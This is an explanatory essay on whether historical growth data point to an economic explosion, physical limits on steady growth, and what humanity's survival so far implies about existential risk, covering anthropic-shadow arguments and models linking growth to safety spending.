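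Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them only to data before 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred formula also implies that the world economy should have been doubling about every 13 years by 2020, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. A stronger claim would be hard to defend, because there are only two earlier changes of mode to learn from.

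### Roodman's curve

Roodman wanted to know whether a single rule could account for the whole record, including its shocks. He used estimates of gross world product (GDP for the whole world) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His equation makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy raised to a power, B. Growth is steady if B is zero and speeds up as the economy gets bigger if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

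With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. A doubling that took 19 years would be followed by doublings of 13, 9 and 6 years, and so on. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings after that first one would fit into about 41 years.

Roodman's full model also includes random shocks with lasting effects. An early plague, for example, might delay every later invention by centuries. He simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and the actual record stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. An explosion is still inevitable in the model, although he had hoped that randomness would make it only possible. Starting from 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

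The model fits well overall, but its errors follow a pattern. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. In similar tests, the model also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913 and overestimated growth after 1990. A correct model would err in both directions, without long runs in either. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. His curve also puts growth in 2019 well above its actual rate, which helps explain why his date is as early as 2047.

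Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, rather than as a forecast. For example, new inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but still allows enormous growth. If another economic explosion comes, he thinks AI would be the most plausible cause.

He also added natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows. In that simulation, output soared, then crashed as resources ran out. Because the simulated people never change their behaviour as resources run short, he takes the result only as a sign of direction. He concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, and that output might one day "spike or plunge".

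### How much depends on the ancient figures?

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all needed numbers for periods that left few records. Kremer and Hanson relied on the same atlas of historical population for most of the period since 10,000 BCE, so their results are not independent. Roodman's earliest figure, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

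Kremer argues that random errors in population estimates would bias the data against his theory. If historians underestimate population in one century, growth into the next will look too fast, and small populations will seem to grow quickly. This is a good reply to concerns about random errors, but it would not apply if historians had made the same wrong assumption about many centuries.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that growth tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. When he used only population data from before 1700, his estimate for the equivalent of Roodman's B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with either steady growth or a good deal of acceleration. Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to support much of a conclusion either way.

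Christiano tried a simpler check in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it grow 13,000-fold. In Kremer's table, population grew only about 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano acknowledged that this conclusion depends heavily on the figure for the year 0. If the economy only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, much closer to 42. An error in the estimate for the year 0 could therefore account for most of the apparent acceleration before industrialization.

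Garfinkel also doubts that one rule governed growth in such different societies. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers. Farmers increased their total output by clearing land and improving crops, while industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. He considers separate growth phases at least as plausible as a single noisy curve.

Roodman replied that an explosion does not require the growth rate to rise in exact proportion to output, because any B above zero eventually produces one. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in bursts and that all the bursts may be behind us, but argued that even a small chance of another should make forecasters take extreme outcomes more seriously. Garfinkel's critique greatly weakens the case for any precise date, such as 2047. It is less damaging to the claim that growth rates can change greatly, because the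 evidence for the industrial acceleration does not depend on ancient data.

### Why steady growth must end

The modern trend cannot continue forever either. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky considers what would happen if the economy grew 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would double about every 35 years, or some 234 times, and end up around 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Using a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, he calculates that the galaxy contains about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would have to support about six economies as large as today's. People could not get beyond the galaxy for more resources in that time, even at the speed of light.

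Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier calculation by Hanson, who assumed a doubling every 15 years. At that rate the economy would grow 10^70-fold in about 3,500 years. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) applies the same reasoning to energy use, assuming growth of 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. Karnofsky calculates from its figures that humanity would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

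Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* responds to readers who objected that people can create more value without using more material. A better medicine, for example, may be worth far more than an old one without containing more atoms. Karnofsky grants that a civilisation might support several of today's economies per atom, but only after a transformation greater than any in history. The calculation is therefore a very strong argument but not a strict proof.

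Another common reaction, which Karnofsky discusses in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, was that the limit is too far away to matter. The objection is fair for forecasts of this century. Growth could continue at 2% for 1,000 years and make the economy about 400 million times larger, a factor still far smaller than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Physical limits mean that the trend will end, but they give no reason to expect it to end soon.

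Karnofsky describes three ways the current growth trend could end: stagnation, an explosion or a collapse. Stagnation could come gradually, as discoveries become harder to make or physical limits begin to constrain growth. It could also come from falling birth rates.

In an equation that Jones proposed in 1992 and Kremer discusses, the amount of new technology each year depends on population and existing technology, but each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. In the long run, technology grows at the rate n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate and φ, a number below 1, measures how much existing knowledge helps research. If φ is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year.

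If population stops growing, technology continues to improve, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If population shrinks, technology has a ceiling. For example, if φ is still 0.5 and technology is growing by 2% a year when population begins to fall by 1% a year, technology would approach four times its starting level. Progress could be faster if a larger share of people became researchers, though that share cannot rise forever. AI systems that did research could make progress independent of birth rates.

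An explosion would also end in slower growth, and the new growth mode could be brief, with stagnation afterwards. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year would reach the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy within about 250 years, and one doubling every month would reach it within 20 years.

He says collapse "isn't suggested by the charts", but he adds it to the list because of arguments about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The growth figures do not help anyone choose among these outcomes, because all of them are consistent with past growth.

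### What growth figures say about catastrophe

Starting from 2019, Roodman's model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. A reader could easily mistake this figure for an estimate of humanity's chance of survival. Output would never explode if humanity died out first, so the figure taken literally implies almost no chance of extinction before the explosion. Roodman does not take it literally. He names climate change, nuclear winter and a bioengineered pandemic among the most likely causes of a large negative shock, and his calculation does not allow for the possibility that the model is wrong.

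The data contain nothing like an existential catastrophe. World population falls only once in Kremer's table, from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, the century of the Black Death. A model fitted to shocks of this size, a drop of less than 3%, cannot provide a reliable probability of human extinction. The only complete loss in Kremer's evidence is the extinction on Flinders Island of a tiny, isolated group with very simple technology.

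A steady-growth forecast that incomes will be five times higher in 2100 assumes that people will still be alive to earn them, so it cannot be evidence that they will survive.

The acceleration gives little support to pessimists either. An economy that grows ever faster may be heading for a great change, but the equation does not imply that the change will be a disaster. Output crashed in Roodman's simulation because he assumed that growth would consume a resource essential to the economy.

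## What does survival so far say about the chance of catastrophe?

Economic data contain no existential catastrophe, and that absence is evidence about the risk. If the risk of existential catastrophe had been 10% a year since 1945, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching 2026, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. Survival is much weaker evidence against a rate of 1% or 0.1% a year, either of which would be alarming.

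### Natural hazards

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of the human species to set an upper limit on the annual chance that asteroids, volcanoes, diseases or any other natural cause will wipe it out. The method covers even undiscovered natural dangers. It assumes that the risk of extinction, μ, is the same every year, so the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). The paper then rejects values of μ that would make humanity's survival to date very unlikely.

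Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the natural risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000, it would have one chance in ten, so they are modestly confident that the risk is below 1 in 87,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the same one-in-ten chance gives an annual risk below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

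The figure for the genus is a less secure guide to one species, because *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out during those 2 million years while the lineage survived. All the limits also depend on how well each rate fits the record, not on how probable the rate is, so someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one after seeing the same fossils.

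Evidence from other species supports the low figures. Estimates for mammals run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more common, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but people survived the worst of the last 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the 1 in 870,000 figure when they leave natural risks out of their model of growth and survival.

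These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the life of the species. For more than 99.9% of the past 200,000 years, nuclear weapons did not exist, so surviving that time is no evidence about nuclear war. The limits apply only partly to natural disease, because modern travel can spread an outbreak that would once have stayed local. If the annual risk of extinction from a natural disease is now above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied it at least 14-fold, or 870-fold on the tightest limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but acknowledge that this judgement relies far more on speculation.

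### The years since 1945

The record for human-made dangers is much shorter. It is usually counted from the first atomic bombs in 1945, which gives 81 years without an existential catastrophe. If the hazard rate were 3.7% a year, humanity would survive that long only 5% of the time, since e^(−81 × 0.037) is about 0.05. This makes 3.7% the 95% upper bound on the annual rate. The bound is very loose, because at that rate humanity would have only about a 2% chance of surviving another century.

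Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year is a trial, 81 years without a catastrophe give an estimate of 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The record of survival does little to distinguish a safe world from a dangerous one, and neither number reflects this. The table gives the chance of surviving the 81 years at various constant rates of catastrophe.

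| Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026 | Chance of catastrophe over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

Someone in 1945 might have thought the annual hazard rate was equally likely to be zero or 0.1%. After 81 years of survival, that person should put the chance of a zero rate at 52%. Survival has barely changed the odds, even though a 0.1% annual rate means nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe each century. If the alternative to zero were 1% a year, the chance of a zero rate would rise only to 69%. Lowering the 95% upper bound on the annual rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, or until roughly the year 4940.

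Laplace's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that, before any evidence, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In a comment on Robert Harling's *A toy model for technological existential risk* (2020), Nuño Sempere objected that Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high, because it implies that an event that has never happened will happen eventually. He would allow some chance that the danger does not exist at all.

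His objection changes the estimate greatly. If there was a 50% chance in 1945 that the hazard rate was zero, and the other 50% was spread evenly over all possible rates, then 81 years of survival raise the chance of zero hazard to 99%. The estimated risk for next year drops from 1.2% to about 1 in 6,900. But most of that confidence comes from comparing safety with absurd alternatives, such as a 40% or 70% annual risk. If the alternatives run only from 0 to 1% a year, survival raises the chance of zero hazard from 50% to just 59%. The same 81 years give different answers because the starting assumptions differ. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* goes further, saying that past event data cannot quantify such risks. The data can set an upper limit, but it is too high to be reassuring.

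### Bostrom's urn and a changing hazard

Even the 3.7% limit assumes that the hazard rate has been constant. If the rate has changed, survival limits only its average. A rate that rose steadily from zero in 1945 could be as high as 7.4% today and still average 3.7%. A sudden change is even harder to detect. If the rate had been 0.1% for 80 years and then jumped to 5% in the 81st, the chance of surviving all 81 years would be 88%, compared with 92% if it had never jumped.

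Bostrom illustrates such jumps by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that makes the world dangerous as soon as someone invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". Under that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone abhors, nor can they reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. A cheap homemade bomb is one kind of black ball. Another is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever country strikes first, so that even cautious governments feel pressure to attack.

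In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability begins with a discovery and ends when protection becomes affordable. He also says that the European inventions that made it possible to cross oceans and conquer distant lands could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These societies had survived for thousands of years, but they could not have predicted the conquest from that record.

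Harling combined the urn with Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of drawing a black ball in the next century. In his version, a black ball means human extinction. If n draws have all been harmless, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). It is hard to decide what counts as a draw, and he tried four definitions.

| One draw from the urn | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
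|---|---|---|---|
| A year, counting from the start of farming | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year, counting from about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, from 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output, from 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

Harling noticed that the size of a draw barely affected his results but was not sure why. It has little effect because, when the numbers of past draws (n) and future draws (m) are both large, the answer is close to m/(n + m), which depends only on the ratio of future to past activity. Counting output in millions of dollars instead of billions therefore makes almost no difference.

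The bottom row poses a problem for the track-record argument. At the 2% annual growth Harling assumed, the world will produce more than nine times as much in the next century as it has since 1750. If inventions come with economic activity, most of the draws are still to come. An optimist who expects faster growth should therefore think humanity has survived a smaller share of them.

None of the four percentages is a good estimate of the actual risk, because people do not invent things blindly and know a good deal about how hard existing technologies are to misuse. Harling himself warns against taking the model literally, and says that black balls may lie deeper in the urn, where only more powerful technology can reach them. Protective inventions could also make later draws safer, as Deutsch argues. The model is useful mainly for showing that the same record of survival can support an estimate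 of 1% or 90%, depending on how one counts. If the danger comes mainly from developing new technologies rather than living with old ones, counting calendar years is probably the wrong choice.

### Nuclear near misses

A record without catastrophes can still contain close calls. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sempere suggested that close calls like this are a better guide than Laplace's rule to the risk from technologies that already exist.

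Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a rough calculation of the risk of human extinction in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction through nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000. This is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes, and more than 250 times their tightest one. But the calculation depends on one participant's judgement and an illustrative figure of 0.1%.

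The risk from nuclear crises depends on how often they occur, how likely each is to become a nuclear war, and how likely such a war is to be an existential catastrophe. Near misses are direct evidence only about how often crises occur. If there had been 10 serious crises since 1945, all ending without nuclear war, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of becoming a war. At 10 crises in 81 years, the annual chance of war would be about 1.0%. If historians then found evidence of another 10, the chance per crisis would fall to 1 in 22 and the annual chance of war would be about 1.1%. Doubling the number of known near misses hardly changes the estimate, because each newly discovered crisis also ended without nuclear war.

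The same list of 20 nuclear incidents can be read as a run of good luck or as evidence that the safeguards work. To settle the matter, historians would have to find out how close each crisis came to war. The 1983 false alarm, for example, is strong evidence of danger if Petrov's superiors would have launched missiles on his word alone, but much weaker evidence if several other people would have checked the warning and doubted it.

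Near misses also provide little information about whether a nuclear war would end humanity. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments in which people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. With a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, the annual risk of extinction would be 1 in 100,000 if 0.1% of such wars caused extinction and 1 in 1,000 if 10% did. One reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argued that few past events, if any, were near misses for total extinction. Near misses are therefore better evidence that nuclear war is a serious danger than that the hazard rate is high.

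### Survivorship bias and the anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias arises when someone studies only the cases that survived a process and treats them as typical. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a man who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would have found living centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would have been evidence that it is healthy.

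Lists of false alarms about technology are often biased because they leave out warnings that proved right, such as those about passenger airships and certain pesticides. In a 2023 debate on AI, for example, LeCun recalled that Socrates had feared writing and that the Catholic Church had feared the printing press. A historian could remove this bias by collecting every warning, whatever came of it, but this wouldn't work for existential catastrophes because nobody would be left to write about the ones that happened.

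Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could kill all observers, because people can only look back on histories that someone survived. They call the part of possible history that nobody could live to see the anthropic shadow. In one of their examples, a disaster has a 50% chance of occurring in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 would have no disaster in the first period, and 50 would have one and survive. The inhabitants of these 550 worlds would find a disaster in only 1 history out of 11, which understates the true rate of 1 in 2 by a factor of 5.5. If the disaster always killed everyone, all survivors would find no past disasters, however dangerous their world was.

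The idea also appears in earlier papers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that the object that hit Earth at the end of the age of dinosaurs had to be within a narrow range of sizes for humans to evolve. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered cosmic events that could destroy whole regions of space. They argued that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out that such events typically happen every 1,000 years.

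Earth's long survival doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If such events were common, most planets with observers would have formed early enough for observers to evolve before one struck. Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they inferred with 95% confidence that the events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

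Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow could distort their limits on the extinction rate by adding a random delay before humans become able to study their past. When the extinction rate is high, most species die before reaching that stage, and the few that reach it get there unusually fast. Their scientists would see a short history, so a record of 200,000 years is still evidence of a low rate. In the simplest version of the model, the correction loosens the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at most, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

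The correction becomes large only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

### The case against the shadow

Thomas argues there is no bias to correct. He agrees that survivors tend to find too few disasters in their past, but says they must also consider their own survival, which is more likely if disasters are rare. The two effects cancel out exactly.

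For example, suppose geologists on some planet know that 90% of great eruptions kill everyone, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Their records cover 11 periods and contain one eruption. Among planets that survive for 11 periods, this record is 3.9 times as common when the chance is 1 in 2, which is the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive that long when the chance is 1 in 11. Combining the two ratios favours the lower chance by 280 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a suspect coin 11 times and got one head would reach the same odds between the same two chances, even though the tosses have no effect on survival.

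Thomas adds a Martian, Jill, whose existence does not depend on Earth's volcanoes. She can study Earth's history without any selection effect, so she should conclude that the true rate is close to the one she observes. A human who knows everything Jill knows has the same evidence about volcanoes and should conclude the same. His inability to observe a fatal eruption does not matter, because only the evidence people have should affect their beliefs. Thomas also rejects the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried, because it takes for granted that humans survived long enough to do science, and that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

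An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *against anthropic shadow*, reaches the same result and tests it with a game of Russian roulette. A player chooses at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, survives the first round and must play again. If survival were uninformative, it would not matter which gun the player used next. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. A reader objected that existing should not count as evidence, because nobody can observe their own non-existence. The roulette player could not have observed their own death either, but should still keep the same gun.

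*against anthropic shadow* identifies one case in which the anthropic shadow would still apply. If there are very many inhabited planets, some will survive whatever the disaster rate. Observers who reason as random members of the group living at one particular stage of planetary history then learn nothing about that rate from being alive. The essay rejects this choice of group as arbitrary. A related post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, argues that the shadow disappears under both leading theories of how to reason about one's place among observers.

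The critics have the stronger case for a single planet, because the calculation needs only ordinary probability. Their case is weaker when the number of observers matters. Thomas assumes that someone who knows a coin's bias should expect heads at that rate, even if the toss will decide how many people ever live. He acknowledges that this is contentious. Rejecting it may lead philosophers to the doomsday argument, which treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If trillions more were to come, anyone alive today would be surprisingly early, so the argument implies that a shorter future is more likely.

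*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of the doomsday argument and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%, or about 18% a century. Like the revived version of the anthropic shadow argument, this conclusion depends on which group of observers people count themselves among. The paper argues that having several possible groups is not a problem as long as the choice among them is unbiased, but many philosophers doubt that an unbiased choice exists. The figure depends too heavily on this dispute to serve as an independent estimate of the hazard rate.

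The dispute matters less for the years since 1945 than its intensity suggests. If the shadow is complete, survival is no evidence, so someone who began with even odds between zero hazard and a hazard of 0.1% a year should still give zero hazard a 50% chance. If the critics are right, that chance rises to 52%, or to 69% if the alternative was a hazard of 1% a year. Rejecting the shadow therefore restores the 3.7% limit and little else, while accepting it removes the limit without giving any reason to think the risk is high.

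Catastrophes that leave survivors avoid the problem of selection effects. Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. People would remember such an event, and none has happened since 1945. The 3.7% limit therefore holds for catastrophes of that size on nearly any view of selection effects. If only one in ten of them were existential, the limit on existential risk would fall to 0.37% a year, which still allows a 31% risk over a century. Nobody has observed enough global disasters to know the actual share, which may differ between a nuclear war and an engineered plague.

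## Do richer societies become safer?

Survival since 1945 sets only a loose limit on the hazard rate, so anyone who expects the rate to fall as the world grows richer needs another reason. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most developed one in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that new technology may raise the hazard rate at first, but that it also makes people rich enough to pay for safety, which can eventually lower the rate. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, a similar claim about pollution. They derive the curve from equations with illustrative hazard rates, and nobody has observed one.

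Aschenbrenner posted a first draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, in a thread called *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Trammell, who had supervised the work, later became a co-author. In their December 2024 version, they argued that faster growth typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In their December 2025 revision, they instead ask which growth rate would minimize that chance.

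### Passing through danger faster

State risk lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals carry a state risk, because someone might use them in any year that they exist. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as a natural example. An asteroid is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029, because more time will have passed.

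Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world that has only state risk and no safety policy. Each level of technology, A, has its own hazard rate, which is always above zero. Long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, so the hazard rate must fall towards zero fast enough. If it were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it would approach zero, but cumulative risk would grow without limit. If it fell by the same percentage every year, cumulative risk would be finite.

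They then add up the risk across levels of technology instead of across years. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, which halves cumulative risk.

For example, a society might have to pass through three levels of technology, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, before reaching complete safety.

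| | 50 years at each level | 25 years at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative risk | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Chance of long-run survival | 78% | 88% |
| Chance of surviving the first 50 years | 95% | 90% |

The faster-growing society is more likely to survive in the long run but less likely to survive the first 50 years, because it reaches the most dangerous level sooner. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes would therefore have a reason to slow growth, while those who care about the distant future would have a reason to speed it up.

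A society that stopped at the second level would face a hazard of 0.3% a year forever, giving it about a 5% chance of lasting another thousand years. Going backwards would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

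The argument depends on society becoming safe at some point. If it never does, a temporary burst of growth cannot prevent an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this first model gives no reason to expect safety, so anyone who speeds up progress on the basis of the model acts on "blind hope".

### Paying for safety

To supply a reason, they add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger. Actual consumption is

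C = Ax

where A is now the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share it chooses to consume, between 0 and 1. The rest goes on safety, which includes both direct spending, such as monitoring for new diseases, and the income people lose when a government bans a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α says how strongly technology raises the hazard rate and β says how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, the hazard rate doubles. If they consume half the share, it falls to a quarter.

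If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves. The technology doubles the hazard rate, but halving x cuts it to a quarter of that, so it ends up half as high as before. Holding consumption constant lowers the hazard rate whenever β is greater than α. If β were less than or equal to α, people could reduce the hazard rate only by cutting their consumption, eventually to zero.

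While society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, because extra consumption is very valuable to poor people and the future they would be protecting is poor too. The hazard rate therefore rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, another 1% of consumption matters less to them than the danger it brings, so the planner begins to cut x and the hazard rate starts to fall.

The planner does not have to care much about distant generations. The simulation uses a discount rate of 2% a year, so well-being a century from now counts only about 14% as much as well-being today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that greater wealth affects safety policy much as greater patience does. This matters for the optimists' case because voters and governments are often impatient.

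### Why γ must exceed 1

Whether the hazard rate falls far enough depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 1.5, it is worth about 35% as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much.

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set well-being to zero at the consumption level where life is no better than death. With γ at 1.5, someone who consumes four times that amount has a well-being of 1, someone who consumes 100 times that amount has 1.8, and no amount of consumption can raise well-being to 2.

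The planner compares the benefit of 1% more consumption with the danger it adds, which is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of humanity's future. If γ is 1.5, another 1% of consumption brings only half as much benefit once people are four times richer. By then, the value of the future has almost stopped growing because well-being is near its ceiling. The planner therefore accepts only about half the hazard rate. As people grow richer, the acceptable rate keeps shrinking, and cumulative risk is finite.

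If γ is 0.5, by contrast, another 1% of consumption is worth twice as much once people are four times richer. The value of the future grows in the same proportion, so the planner keeps accepting roughly the same hazard rate, and a catastrophe eventually happens. Faster growth can then shorten humanity's expected lifetime by moving a poor but fairly safe society to a permanently higher hazard rate. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

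A γ just above 1 makes survival possible but not likely. The table uses the model's long-run rate of decline, with 2% growth, α = 1 and β = 2. For simplicity, the hazard rate in every case peaks at 0.18% a year and then declines at the long-run rate.

| γ | Yearly fall in the hazard rate | Cumulative risk after the peak | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.45 | 64% |
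| 2 | 0.67% | 0.27 | 76% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.18 | 84% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics, and cite several studies that support values above 1. One infers γ from how much people choose to work when their pay changes. That is reasonable evidence about people at today's incomes, but the survival result depends on γ staying above 1 at incomes nobody has ever had.

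### The 2024 simulation

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats its 75th year as the present. Its hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The rate rises to roughly 0.18% over about the next 25 years, then falls. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival from today onward.

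The 65% figure depends on values of δ̄, α and β that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose to produce a hazard rate of 0.1% today and a peak around the hundredth year, partly so that the graph would be clear. Different values would move the peak by decades or centuries, so the figure is not a forecast.

The hazard rate falls very slowly after its peak. At 0.4% a year, it takes more than 170 years to halve, and about nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. The planner's sacrifices also become enormous. In the long run, x falls by 1.2% a year, so after two centuries of decline at that pace, people would consume only about 9% of what they could afford. Because of technological growth, they would still consume about five times as much as when the decline began. Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its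 output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, since it leaves out both income lost to regulation and spending that also guards against smaller disasters.

They also calculate the effect of technology suddenly jumping ten years ahead. Humanity would skip a decade at a hazard rate of 0.10% to 0.12% a year, which would reduce cumulative risk by 0.011 and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the danger in the simulation lasts for centuries. A one-off risk of about 1.1% from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

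The hazard rate keeps falling only while technology keeps growing. If growth stopped 500 years after the peak, the rate would stay at about 0.024% a year, and humanity would last on average about another 4,000 years. Growth can also be too slow for long-run survival. If technology grew as a power of time, the exponent would have to be greater than 5, given the simulation's values of α, β and γ. Someone who expects shrinking populations to bring technological progress close to a halt therefore cannot rely on this route to safety.

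### When development itself is the danger

Transition risk comes from developing a new technology and does not depend on how long people then live with it. In slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of experiments in a frontier virology laboratory and of an AI system whose effects are immediate but unknown in advance. To represent this kind of risk, they let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well:

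δ = δ̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

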